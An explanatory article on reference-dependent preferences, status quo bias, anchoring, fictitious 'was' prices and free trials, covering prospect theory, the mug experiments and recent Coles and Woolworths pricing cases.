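# Exploiting Reference-Dependent and Status-Quo-Biased Agents by Setting Defaults and Expectations

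## Reference points, loss aversion and the pull of the status quo, 1979 to 1991

An agent has reference-dependent preferences if it judges outcomes partly by comparing them with another outcome, called the reference point. The reference point may be what the agent already has, what it expects to get, or a number that someone has shown it. An agent has a status quo bias if it picks an option more often because that option is the current or pre-selected one. Both tendencies matter to a counterparty, such as a seller, an employer or a platform, because it often decides which box on a form starts out ticked, which price appears first, or what the customer takes home before paying. The agents in most of the research are people, though researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on AI systems that shop and negotiate for their users.

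### Gains, losses and the two-part utility

In the standard economic model, a person ranks the available outcomes and picks the best, and a label such as "current plan" makes no difference. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a different account of how people choose between gambles, called prospect theory. It replaced utility over total wealth with a value function over changes from a reference point. The function has a kink at that point because it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called "loss aversion". It also flattens in both directions, so going from a $10 loss to a $20 loss hurts more than going from a $1,010 loss to a $1,020 loss. People with such a function tend to be cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

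Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the 1979 theory from risky choices to riskless ones, such as swapping one good for another. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, estimated that the value function is about twice as steep for losses as for gains when the sums of money are small or moderate.

A value function over changes alone leaves something out, since people also care about the goods themselves. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, therefore added two parts together, and later work on prices and wages took over their formula:

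u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

Here c is what the person ends up with and r is the reference point. The term m is consumption utility, the ordinary satisfaction from goods and money, and n is gain-loss utility, which comes from comparing c with r. The simplest version leaves out the flattening. For each dimension of the outcome, it takes the difference between consumption utility and its reference level, then multiplies a gain by η (eta) and a loss by ηλ (eta times lambda). The parameter η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to consumption utility, and λ is the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight, which is greater than 1 for a loss-averse person.

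Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3, and a lamp priced at $15 gives its user $20 worth of consumption utility. The lamp and money are separate dimensions.

| Starts with | Choice | Consumption utility | Lamp, gain or loss | Money, gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | Buy | 20 − 15 = 5 | +20 | −45 | −20 |
| No lamp | Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | Sell | 15 | −60 | +15 | −30 |
| Lamp | Keep | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

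The person without a lamp will not pay $15 for one worth $20 to them, and the same person with a lamp will not sell it for $15. At price p, buying yields 40 − 4p, so the most they will pay is $10. Selling yields 2p − 60, against 20 for keeping the lamp, so the least they will accept is $40. At any price between $10 and $40, they neither buy nor sell. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that, when outcomes are certain, anyone willing to leave their reference point for an alternative would strictly prefer the alternative if it were the reference point.

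The result depends largely on keeping the dimensions separate. A buyer who first netted the price against the lamp would see a $5 gain and would buy at any price up to $20, as in the textbook model. The value λ = 3 is also consistent with the 2-to-1 estimate, because losing a dollar lowers utility by 1 + 3 = 4 and gaining one raises it by 1 + 1 = 2.

The buyer's side of the example may not be realistic. Kahneman and colleagues thought that people do not feel money spent on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high, and that a shop does not feel a loss when it sells its stock. If so, the buyer would be willing to pay more than $10. In their experiments with coffee mugs, trade was limited mainly because owners were reluctant to sell.

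### How strong is the pull?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser introduced the term "status quo bias" in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, at Boston University and Harvard. In one problem, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Each student saw one version of the problem. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the others, much of the money is already in one of the four investments, and the student is told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. The share choosing municipal bonds was 32% in the neutral version, 47% when the great-uncle already held the bonds and 21% when he held something else.

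The groups behind those percentages were small (19 students in one case), so the pooled results carry more weight. Across the whole set of problems, 46 of 66 comparisons showed the same order, with an option most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo. Two fitted lines sum up the data:

share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

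share as alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

When two options are equally popular, the one presented as the status quo gets about 59% of choices. With four, its share rises from 25% to about 38%. The proportional increase is largest for unpopular options. An option that 10% of people choose when there is no status quo gets about 25% when it is the status quo. A counterparty who sets the starting position would therefore get the largest relative gain by assigning it to a product that few people would otherwise choose.

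Two other problems in the questionnaire measured the size of the status quo effect. In one, students played a water commissioner and divided scarce water between a town and its farmers, after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000, they gave 200,000. Their average allocations therefore differed by about a quarter as much as the earlier figures did. In the other problem, about moving offices, students would pay the equivalent of 10.1% of the rent to move from an older building to a better one, but wanted a 22.4% cut to move the other way.

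The results were weaker when students created their own status quo. They leased an airline fleet for one year and then chose again for the next year under a changed economic forecast. Two of the four versions showed a significant bias towards the first year's choice, and in another the differences were in the opposite direction.

No money depended on any of these answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Among Harvard employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of those who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with 22.7% of recent enrollees of the same age. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plans in an ordinary year. Some long-standing members presumably had a good reason to stay, because they did not want to leave their doctors. In a large teachers' retirement scheme, only 28% of the participants surveyed had ever changed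 how they split contributions between bonds and stocks, although changing was free. But new and old participants of the same age mostly chose similar splits, so one cannot tell how much of this persistence was bias.

Car insurance shows the effect of a default more clearly. A default is the option people get if they do nothing. New Jersey's was a cheaper policy with a restricted right to sue, while Pennsylvania's was a more expensive policy with the full right. Kahneman and colleagues report that when researchers presented the two schemes to separate groups in a survey, 23% bought the full right under New Jersey's rules and 53% kept it under Pennsylvania's. The gap was wider among actual drivers, at about 20% and 75%. Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but the survey responses differed in the same direction.

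Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four problems from the 1988 questionnaire in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found the bias in a safety-budget problem, a choice of academic jobs and the inheritance problem, though many individual comparisons in the last two were not statistically significant. They found little or no bias in a choice of car colour. They also calculated that the 1988 study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, which is a reason for some caution about its exact coefficients.

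The effect also appears in conversations with a chatbot. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) gave 756 people three of the problems through a chatbot. After an easy opening task, the results matched the earlier ones in two of the three. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, a larger study with 1,648 people, Pilli and Nallur (2026) found the bias again, and a mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened it in some of the problems. If that holds up, a counterparty who runs the whole conversation could strengthen the bias by making the earlier discussion demanding, as well as choose the default.

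### Loss aversion is one cause among several

Loss aversion predicts all this, but so do several other explanations. The expense or trouble of switching may outweigh the benefit. Working out whether to switch also takes effort, so an employee who once studied the health plans with care may sensibly not do it again. Outside a laboratory, nobody lists the alternatives, and people may not notice that they have a decision to make. They may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever picked it had a reason. People regret a bad result more when it follows from something they did than from doing nothing. And someone whose preferences are too vague to rank two options has no reason to move from one to the other, an idea that later theorists turned into an explicit rule for agents.

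Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that loss aversion could not fully explain the bias, because it also appeared in problems that did not present the options as gains and losses, such as the safety budget, the car colour and the airline leases. They also thought switching costs could not explain it, since the problems' wording or setting ruled such costs out. Their argument is now somewhat weaker. Car colour, the problem with the fewest sensible reasons for keeping the status quo, is the one in which Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce the bias. They suggest that most people know which colours they like and can change the order simply by telling the dealer. This fits the 1988 finding that strong preferences weaken the bias. The safety budget result held up well, but respondents could easily suppose that the agency had reasons for its existing split, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser themselves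 allowed.

A question that doesn't offer the status quo as an option gives better evidence for loss aversion itself. Kahneman and colleagues describe a problem in which the respondent's training post is ending and they must choose between two new jobs. Job A has limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute; job D is moderately sociable with a 60-minute commute. When the training post was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70% chose A, compared with 33% when it was very sociable but 80 minutes away. Respondents could not keep the training post and neither new job was a default, so inertia cannot explain the difference. People were reluctant to give up whichever advantage they were used to.

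The cause of the bias matters to a counterparty because it determines what will undo the effect. A reminder should be enough for someone who had not noticed the choice. A default that people read as advice should influence them less once they stop trusting whoever set it. Loss aversion can persist even when people are attentive and well informed. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the bias to their students afterwards, most accepted the overall pattern but were slightly sceptical that they would show it themselves.

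### What the counterparty can set

A counterparty can use four things: what the agent holds, what happens if the agent does nothing, the first number the agent sees, and what the agent expects. In everyday life these tend to coincide. A tenant holds the flat, the lease renews automatically, last year's rent is the first figure in the renewal letter, and the tenant expects to stay. But each can change without the others. If the lease lapses unless the tenant signs, the tenant still holds the flat, but doing nothing now means leaving it. Psychologists therefore distinguish a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction. In the water problem, the effect came from the first number, the previous commissioner's figure. In an example of Kőszegi and Rabin's, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 may feel a loss even if the new salary is more than they have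 ever earned.

The four methods require different things of the counterparty. Changing what the agent holds usually means parting with goods, at least temporarily. Setting a default requires control of the form or the contract. Naming a number requires almost nothing. Setting an expectation requires some credibility, since a buyer who doesn't believe an announced price won't plan around it. Firms also combine these methods. Samuelson and Zeckhauser noted that telephone and cable companies typically charged a fee for upgrading to a bigger package later but not for downgrading. This made it seem wise to start with the expensive package, which then became the status quo for a predictable share of customers.

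Steering changes which option an agent takes, while exploitation leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another option it had. Suppose a shop uses a pre-ticked box to add a $3 light bulb to every lamp order. One customer needs a bulb and would otherwise have bought the same one for $3 at the corner shop. The box has steered this customer without harming them. Another customer has a drawer full of bulbs and would value one more at $1, but leaves the box ticked. They could have unticked it for free, so they are $2 worse off than they could have been, and the shop has exploited them.

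The sum is easy here because it counts only consumption utility. Once gain-loss utility counts too, a counterparty can hurt an agent by raising their reference point, even if the agent's choice and outcome stay the same. Whether the agent is worse off then depends partly on what the reference point is. Early work mostly took it to be the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin later challenged this view, arguing that people in nearly all of the early experiments could also have expected to keep what they had.

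## First offers and false "regular" prices, from the 1950s to 2026

A counterparty can change the price of a deal simply by naming a number. Psychologists call the number an anchor if it pulls later judgements or offers towards it. An anchor need not be a reference point. A high list price may persuade a buyer that a house is worth more without making them feel that they gain by paying less. A shop's crossed-out "was" price can both make an item seem worth more and make paying less feel like a gain. US regulators have had guidelines on such prices since the 1950s.

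### How far a first number moves a valuation

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had 21 estate agents and 48 students value a house in Tucson, Arizona. Everyone toured the house and received the same packet of information, except that the list price varied from $65,900 to $83,900. Those figures were 12% below and 12% above a professional appraisal. Agents who saw the lowest list price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. Researchers often express such a result as an anchoring index:

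difference between average estimates ÷ difference between anchors = 7,379 ÷ 18,000 = 0.41

The students' index was 0.48, so experience gave the agents little protection. Few agents mentioned the list price when they explained their figures. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 among estate agents.

A list price carries some information, because the owner presumably had a reason for choosing it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used arbitrary numbers instead. They asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price beside each of six products, and to say whether they would buy at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers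 offered about $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered about $16. Depending on the product, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest.

Nearly all the students nonetheless offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an average one. The arbitrary number set the general level of their offers, while their comparisons between similar products remained sensible. In other experiments, people said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first figure influenced their answers even though they had already heard a sample. Ariely and colleagues concluded that experience with a good did not reduce the effect.

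Attempts to reproduce these results have been less successful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on valuations of ordinary goods and none on valuations of lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found no anchoring. Anchoring of factual estimates, such as the height of a mountain, is much more reliable. Klein and colleagues (2014) replicated it in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original ones. A plainly random number may therefore have little effect on the price someone will pay, but most first numbers in trade look as if they could be informative.

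Even a meaningful number can have much less effect in a market than in an experiment. Bucchianeri and Minson (2013), in *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, analysed more than 14,000 home sales. According to The Journalist's Resource, listing a home 10% to 20% above its expected price added only $117 to $163 to the sale price. For homes listed at least 20% above others in the neighbourhood, each 10% of over-pricing added $373 to $513. The percentages given with those amounts imply an average sale price of about $233,000, so adding $23,000 to the list price raised the sale price by roughly $500 at most, or about 2 cents on the dollar, compared with 41 cents for the agents in Tucson. Buyers in a real market can take their time and compare homes, which probably explains much of the difference. The data also didn't support the opposite tactic of listing a home cheaply to start a bidding war.

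### Making the first offer

Suppose the owner of a used car would accept $5,000 and a buyer would pay up to $8,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no deal, so they could settle anywhere in that range. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whichever side made the first offer got the better result, and first offers strongly predicted the final price. Orr and Guthrie (2005) combined the results of earlier negotiation studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening number and the outcome.

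Galinsky's explanation, in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, is that a high price draws attention to an item's good features and a low one to its flaws. Estate agents who see a high list price think about the spacious rooms and forget the small yard. Mechanics who hear a low price for a car concentrate on its worn belts and overlook the low mileage. This suggests that negotiators can defend themselves by looking for information that points the other way. In the 2001 experiments, the first mover's advantage disappeared when the other side thought about the first mover's alternatives or limit, or about their own target.

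Moving first can also be a mistake. A seller who knows too little may ask for too little. If the car's owner asks for $6,000, they lose any chance of getting the buyer's $8,000. Galinsky advises first movers to know how the market, the other side and they themselves value the item (Columbia Business School, *Surprising secret behind negotiating win*). A first offer may also reveal too much. *The First-Mover Disadvantage* (Loschelder, Swaab and colleagues, 2014) studied negotiations over several issues, on some of which the two sides wanted the same thing. When the first offer revealed this, the recipient could pretend to concede and demand something in return, and the first mover did worse.

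Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, found that extreme offers caused offence and that recipients with little power were more likely to walk away. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, warned that an aggressive first offer could damage the negotiator's reputation and so lose more in later dealings than it gained. A very precise price, such as €978,781.63, anchors amateurs more strongly than a round one, but according to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, experts may react against it.

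### Why a crossed-out price sells

A shop doesn't usually negotiate, so it prints its first number on the ticket, as in "was $100, now $60". If the shop sold the product at $100 for a long time, the ticket gives shoppers accurate information. A fictitious reference price is one that the shop never really charged, or charged only briefly so that it could advertise a reduction. Holding genuine sales at unpredictable times is a different technique. Armstrong and Chen's *Discount Pricing* (2020) models why a discounted price might attract more buyers than the same low price on its own. It distinguishes between what shoppers infer from the old price and the pleasure of paying less than it.

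Shoppers can infer a product's quality from its past price. Suppose a good jacket is worth $90 to a shopper and a poor one $40, and the shopper can't tell them apart. If each is equally likely, the shopper will pay up to $65. A shop could have sold jackets at a high price last month only if informed customers thought they were good, so a true "was" price shows that the jacket is good, and the shopper will pay up to $90. But a shop with poor jackets can print the same "was" price. If it then charges $80, the shopper pays twice what the jacket is worth to them. This exploits the shopper even if they have ordinary preferences, with no loss aversion. More suspicious shoppers would avoid the trick by ignoring every "was" price, but an honest shop could then no longer use its past prices to show that its jackets were good. Armstrong and Chen also considered shoppers who treat a discount as a sign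 that they are unlikely to find the product cheaper elsewhere, and so stop looking.

The other effect depends on gain-loss utility. Take a lamp worth $20 to a shopper, again with η = 1 and λ = 3, and suppose the shopper feels a gain or loss only over the price. A shopper who thinks of $15 as the normal price will pay no more than $16.25, because every dollar above $15 counts as a loss. If a ticket convinces the same shopper that the normal price is $30, buying at price p gives them:

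(20 − p) + (30 − p)

This is positive at any price below $25. At $24 the shopper pays $4 more than the lamp is worth to them, and they buy it because they also feel they are saving $6. Whether the shop has exploited them depends on whether that feeling counts as a benefit. The feeling rests on a false statement and would disappear if the shopper learned the lamp's real price history, which seems a good reason not to count it.

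Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, asked people to imagine lying on a hot beach and to say the most they would let a friend pay for a bottle of their favourite beer. The median answer was $2.65 if the friend was buying it from a smart hotel and $1.50 if from a run-down grocery shop. The beer and the beach were the same, which largely rules out quality as an explanation. The difference came from the price people expected each place to charge.

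Evidence from real shops is thinner. In *Fake Discounts Drive Real Revenues in Retail*, Ngwe (2018) used sales records from a fashion company's outlet stores, where customers almost never paid the list price. He estimated that adding a dollar to the list price raised the chance of a sale about as much as cutting the actual price by 77 cents. If that is right, false list prices were worth a great deal to this company. But one company's outlets may not be typical, and it is hard to tell from sales records alone whether customers took the list price as a sign of quality or simply enjoyed the saving.

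### What the law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first issued guidelines on false "regular" prices in 1958. They include the example of a retailer who normally sells pens for $7.50 each. He raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting to sell hardly any, and then advertises the pens as "were $10, now only $7.50". Under the FTC's test, a former price is genuine if the shop offered the product at that price "on a regular basis for a reasonably substantial period of time". The guidelines don't specify a number of days, and a price can pass even if nobody paid it, as long as the shop offered it openly and in good faith.

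The FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967) were still in the US Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. They explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices but aren't binding law in themselves. Much of the enforcement now comes from outside the FTC. National Law Review's *How to Comply With FTC and California Strike-Through Pricing Laws* (2026) lists state authorities and private plaintiffs alongside federal regulators. The trade association ANA (2024) described one private suit against the craft chain Michaels, whose website allegedly offered 20% off everything for more than two years under changing descriptions. The court refused to dismiss the case. The FTC still pursues shops over prices, but when the FTC (2026) and 20 states sued Dollar General in October, they accused it of a different practice, charging more at the till than it had advertised.

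The European Union uses a more mechanical rule. Since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction has had to state the earlier price, which is generally the lowest price it charged during at least the previous 30 days. In one leaflet, the supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29 with a crossed-out price of €1.69 and a 23% discount, and tried to comply by stating in small print that the lowest price of the last 30 days had also been €1.29. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a shop must calculate the discount from the lowest 30-day price, which in this case meant a discount of zero.

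In the largest recent cases, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the country's two biggest supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, in 2024. It alleged that Coles had briefly raised the prices of 245 products and then put them on its "Down Down" promotion. The ACCC's *Court finds that Coles misled customers over Down Down claims* reports increases of at least 15%. The ACCC counted 255 instances, because Coles did this twice with some products. In 249 of them, the promotional price was higher than the price before the increase, and in the other six it was the same.

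Suppose the price of a packet of biscuits rises from $5.00 to $6.50 for four weeks, then drops to $5.50 with a "Down Down" ticket. A shopper who remembers $5.00 sees a price rise of 50 cents, which with η = 1 and λ = 3 feels like a loss of $1.50. A shopper who compares $5.50 with the "was" price of $6.50 from those four weeks sees a discount instead, which feels like a gain of $1.00.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2026), decided on 14 May, the Federal Court examined 14 tickets for 12 sample products and found 13 of them misleading. The other, for a tin of dog food, didn't show a "was" price. Coles had argued that its higher shelf prices were real because its suppliers had raised their prices. Justice Michael O'Bryan largely accepted this. He found that the increases were commercially justifiable and that, unlike the seller in the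 FTC's pen example, Coles had not inflated the "was" prices to make the discounts look bigger and had sold commercial volumes at them. Coles lost because it had kept most of the products at the higher price for only about four weeks, in a business where the prices of packaged groceries rarely changed. O'Bryan concluded that 12 weeks would have been enough.

He took that figure partly from Coles's own earlier policy. K&L Gates's *Discount Or Deception* (2026) therefore advises businesses not to treat 12 weeks as a fixed rule, since another court might choose a different period for goods whose prices change more often. Discounts advertised after the four-week increases would probably have broken the EU rule too, because after 28 days at the higher price, the lowest price of the previous 30 days is still the old one. After five weeks at the higher price, a shop in the EU could advertise the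 reduction, but an Australian supermarket probably could not.

On 4 December 2026 the same judge ruled against Woolworths in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026). He found that its tickets were misleading because it had not sold the products at the earlier price for a reasonable period. Fels (2026), in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*, explains that the case covered 12 sample products from a list of 266, and that Woolworths had typically raised their prices for three to four weeks. The judge found all 12 tickets misleading, although he again accepted that the company's costs had risen. The court will set penalties for both chains in 2027, with a maximum of A$50 million per breach. Fels, a former chair of the ACCC, expects each company to pay hundreds of millions. Neither company had decided whether to appeal.

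### Would competition do the same job?

Some lawyers and economists have doubted that shoppers need such rules. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in *Beyond Nader* (1977) that the agency's cases against false former prices had done little for consumers. Shoppers can compare today's prices in different shops even if the tickets show false former prices. If the law on discounts is strict and vague, a cheap retailer may avoid advertising real reductions, which would help its more expensive rivals. People who buy the same biscuits every week may also learn the usual price.

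The argument about comparing prices is strong for a television that ten websites sell, and weaker for a shop's own-brand coat. It also depends on shoppers actually comparing, and a convincing discount can stop them looking. As for experience, O'Bryan thought that the vast majority of supermarket customers would have no conscious belief about how long a "was" price had applied, only a sense that the discount was genuine. Some customers did notice, since the ACCC had received complaints about the promotion. But a trolley may hold fifty products, and few people will remember what each cost five weeks ago.

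Competition can make the practice worse. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023), in *Competition and the Regulation of Fictitious Pricing*, argued that when rivals advertise inflated discounts, an honest shop loses customers unless it does the same. Changes to the supermarkets' internal policies fit this account. Woolworths had required a product to spend eight to 12 weeks at its previous price before a discount, but relaxed this rule in January and September 2022 amid competitive pressure, according to Taylor (2026), in *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts*. Coles dropped its 12-week minimum in March 2022, and the Federal Court of Australia found that it did so because of perceived pressure from its closest competitor, presumably Woolworths.

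A retailer that gives up discounts while its rivals keep them can also lose revenue. In 2012 the American department store chain JCPenney replaced most of its sales and coupons with lower everyday prices, and its revenue fell by about a quarter that year. It was also changing its brands and stores, so the pricing may not explain the whole fall. A law that applies to every shop at least removes the worry that a rival will keep advertising false discounts. Its effect then depends on the size of the penalties. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, told Reuters that she wanted them to be too large for companies to treat as a cost of doing business (*Australian supermarket Woolworths misled consumers over discounts, court finds*, 2026).

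## Free trials, return rights and the feeling of ownership, 1980 to 2026

Customers who take a product home on trial, or buy it with a right to return it, already have it when they decide whether to keep it. In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler gave a reason to think that this affects their decision. People ask more to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it, a pattern he called the endowment effect and explained by loss aversion. Barberis, in *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics*, traces the idea to a survey in which Thaler asked people how much they would pay to cut their chance of dying in the next year by 0.001, and how much they would want for accepting an increase of the same size. The second figure was roughly ten to a hundred times larger.

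His article, *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice*, also first set out his plan for bringing psychology into economics, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017). One of its examples was a product sold with a two-week trial and a money-back guarantee. In the shop, the customer thinks the most they can lose is the trouble of carrying the product home and back. Two weeks later, they are used to owning it and to having paid for it. Returning it now means giving something up, while keeping it only means forgoing a refund, so they are more likely to keep it.

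### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested the endowment effect with real goods and money. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum that varied by student. The students traded tokens about as often as standard theory predicts, and their median buying and selling prices were the same.

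The experimenters then gave a coffee mug, which cost $6 in the campus shop, to every second student. Everyone examined a mug. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. Since seating decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have been sold. Only a fifth of that number were sold, and the median selling price was more than twice the median buying price. Repeating the market three times made no difference. The token markets had used the same rules, so confusion or the effort of trading could not easily explain the result.

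A later experiment with 77 students added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and chose between a mug and money at each price. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, since both would go home with either a mug or cash, yet sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly. Buyers had to spend their own money but valued the mug about as much as choosers did, so most of the gap between buyers and sellers came from the sellers' higher valuation.

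*The Endowment Effect*, a review by Ericson and Fuster (2013), describes an even simpler test that Knetsch published in 1989. He gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar and later let them swap. About nine in ten kept whichever they had. Among people who started with neither, 44% chose the chocolate.

### How a trial changes the decision

Again with η = 1 and λ = 3, a customer who values the lamp at $20 and feels the price as a loss will pay no more than $10 for it in the shop. If the shop instead lends them the lamp for two weeks and asks for payment at the end, the lamp is part of their reference point by the time they decide. Returning it gives a utility of −60, and keeping it at price p gives 20 − 4p, so they keep it at any price up to $20.

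If the customer pays at the start and can claim a refund, they may get used to having spent the money as well. Keeping the lamp then gives 20 − p, with no gain or loss. Returning it gives p − 60, because the refund now counts as a gain. They keep the lamp at any price up to $40.

People may not feel an ordinary payment as a loss, so the right-hand column of the table weights money lost and money gained equally but keeps λ = 3 for the lamp.

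| Arrangement | Highest price, if paying feels like a loss | Highest price, if money lost and gained count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Buy in the shop | $10 | $20 |
| Try at home, pay later | $20 | $40 |
| Pay first, refund available | $40 | $40 |

In both columns, a customer who would refuse the lamp at $30 in the shop would keep it after paying for it and taking it home. On the last day of the refund period, keeping it is the better choice, with a utility of −10 against −30 for returning it. The customer's mistake was accepting the trial without foreseeing how they would feel. They would have been better off refusing it, so the shop has exploited them, even though it offered a refund. Customers who foresaw the change could protect themselves by refusing the trial, but Loewenstein and Adler (1995) found that people without an object underestimated how much they would value it once they had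 it.

All this assumes that the lamp enters the reference point. Someone who orders three sizes of a shoe, meaning to send two back, probably never thinks of the extra pairs as theirs. If expectations set the reference point, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, a customer who plans to return a product may feel little loss in doing so. Later experiments tested this by varying people's chances of keeping an item.

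### Attachment, learning or forgetting?

During a real trial the customer also learns whether the product suits them, and they may forget to send it back. A mug experiment largely removes both complications, because everyone can inspect the mug and must decide within minutes. Such experiments also suggest that a shop can create attachment without transferring ownership. In a study by Reb and Connolly (2007), the gap between buying and selling prices seemed to come from physical possession rather than legal ownership. Knetsch and Wong (2009) handed people an item and told them that they did not own it yet. The participants were still very reluctant to exchange it, but they had not been told that the item was chosen at random and might have suspected that the other one was worse. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) found that attachment grew with the length of ownership, although the longest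 period they tested was an hour.

Evidence from shops is harder to interpret. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. A policy can be lenient in its deadline, the amount it refunds, the effort it requires, the items it covers, and whether it offers cash or only store credit. Overall, leniency increased purchases more than returns, which helps explain why a shop might profit from it. Branding Strategy Insider's *Motivating Buyers With Reversible Offers* (2022) cites a projection that a lenient policy would add more than $10 million a year to one retailer's profit, but a marketing blog is weak evidence for that figure.

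Return policies that covered more items led to more returns, as RetailWire also noted, while longer deadlines led to fewer. Longer deadlines could reduce returns because customers grow attached to a product over time, or because a customer with 90 days keeps putting off the trip to the post office until the deadline has passed.

*Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a software company randomly gave new users 7, 14 or 30 free days. The best single policy was to give everyone seven days, which is evidence against the idea that attachment simply grows with time. But people may feel little ownership of software they rarely open, so the result is weaker evidence about goods such as a sofa or a coat. When a trial turns into a paid plan unless the customer cancels, the default also influences the outcome.

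### Trials that inform and returns that insure

Economists can explain free trials and refunds without assuming that buyers grow attached to the product. Suppose a lamp will turn out to be worth $30 to half of its buyers and $10 to the rest, and buyers can't tell which until they see it at home. The lamp costs the shop $15, and the shop can resell a returned one as new. Without returns, it can charge everyone $20, for a profit of $5 per customer. With free returns, it can charge $30, and half of the customers will keep the lamp, for a profit of $7.50 per customer. No one keeps a lamp worth less to them than its price.

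In *Information Acquisition and Refunds for Returns*, Matthews and Persico (2007) analyse products of this kind and show that the efficient refund equals the product's salvage value, which is what the seller can still get for a returned item. If a used lamp has a salvage value of $15, a $30 refund will bring back lamps that their owners value at $20, which is wasteful. A monopoly may still offer a generous refund to keep customers uninformed until after they buy, since people who can return a product have less reason to read reviews first. A refund above salvage value therefore does not prove that the seller is counting on attachment.

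A trial can also show that a product is good. *Free product trials* (Schmidbauer, 2019) models a firm that knows its product's quality when its customers do not. Offering a trial distinguishes the firm from average sellers that do not offer one, which raises demand. But the trial also shows each customer how well the product suits them, and those who find it a poor match will pay less. This can reduce profits, so under this explanation some honest firms will sensibly refuse to offer trials.

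The competing explanations predict different results in tests that a retailer could run:

| Test | Learning | Attachment | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask customers the most they would pay, before and after the trial | Some answers rise and others fall | Most answers rise | Little change |
| Remind a random half before the deadline | Little change in returns | Little change in returns | More returns |
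| Let a random half use the product just as much in the shop, without taking it home | Same valuations as home users | Lower valuations than home users | Same valuations as home users |

The first test works best for a familiar product, because a trial of an unknown brand could raise most people's valuations just by showing them that it is good. The last test comes closest to measuring exploitation. If customers who know the product well refuse to buy it in the shop at a price home users will pay, the home users are probably paying for more than its usefulness.

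Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, consider buyers with projection bias, who overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones. A cooling-off period, which gives buyers time to cancel, can help someone who bought in a moment of excitement. In their model, however, neither a mandatory cooling-off period nor a return policy always makes consumers better off.

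### Experienced traders and careful instructions

The economist John List questioned whether the endowment effect survives in real markets. In a 2003 study, he gave people at sports-card and pin shows one collectible and offered to swap it for another. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap, but the most experienced were not. List found the same pattern in 2004 with mugs and chocolate bars at a card show. Dealers presumably had no plans to resell those, which suggests that their willingness to trade isn't limited to goods they see as stock and feel no loss in parting with.

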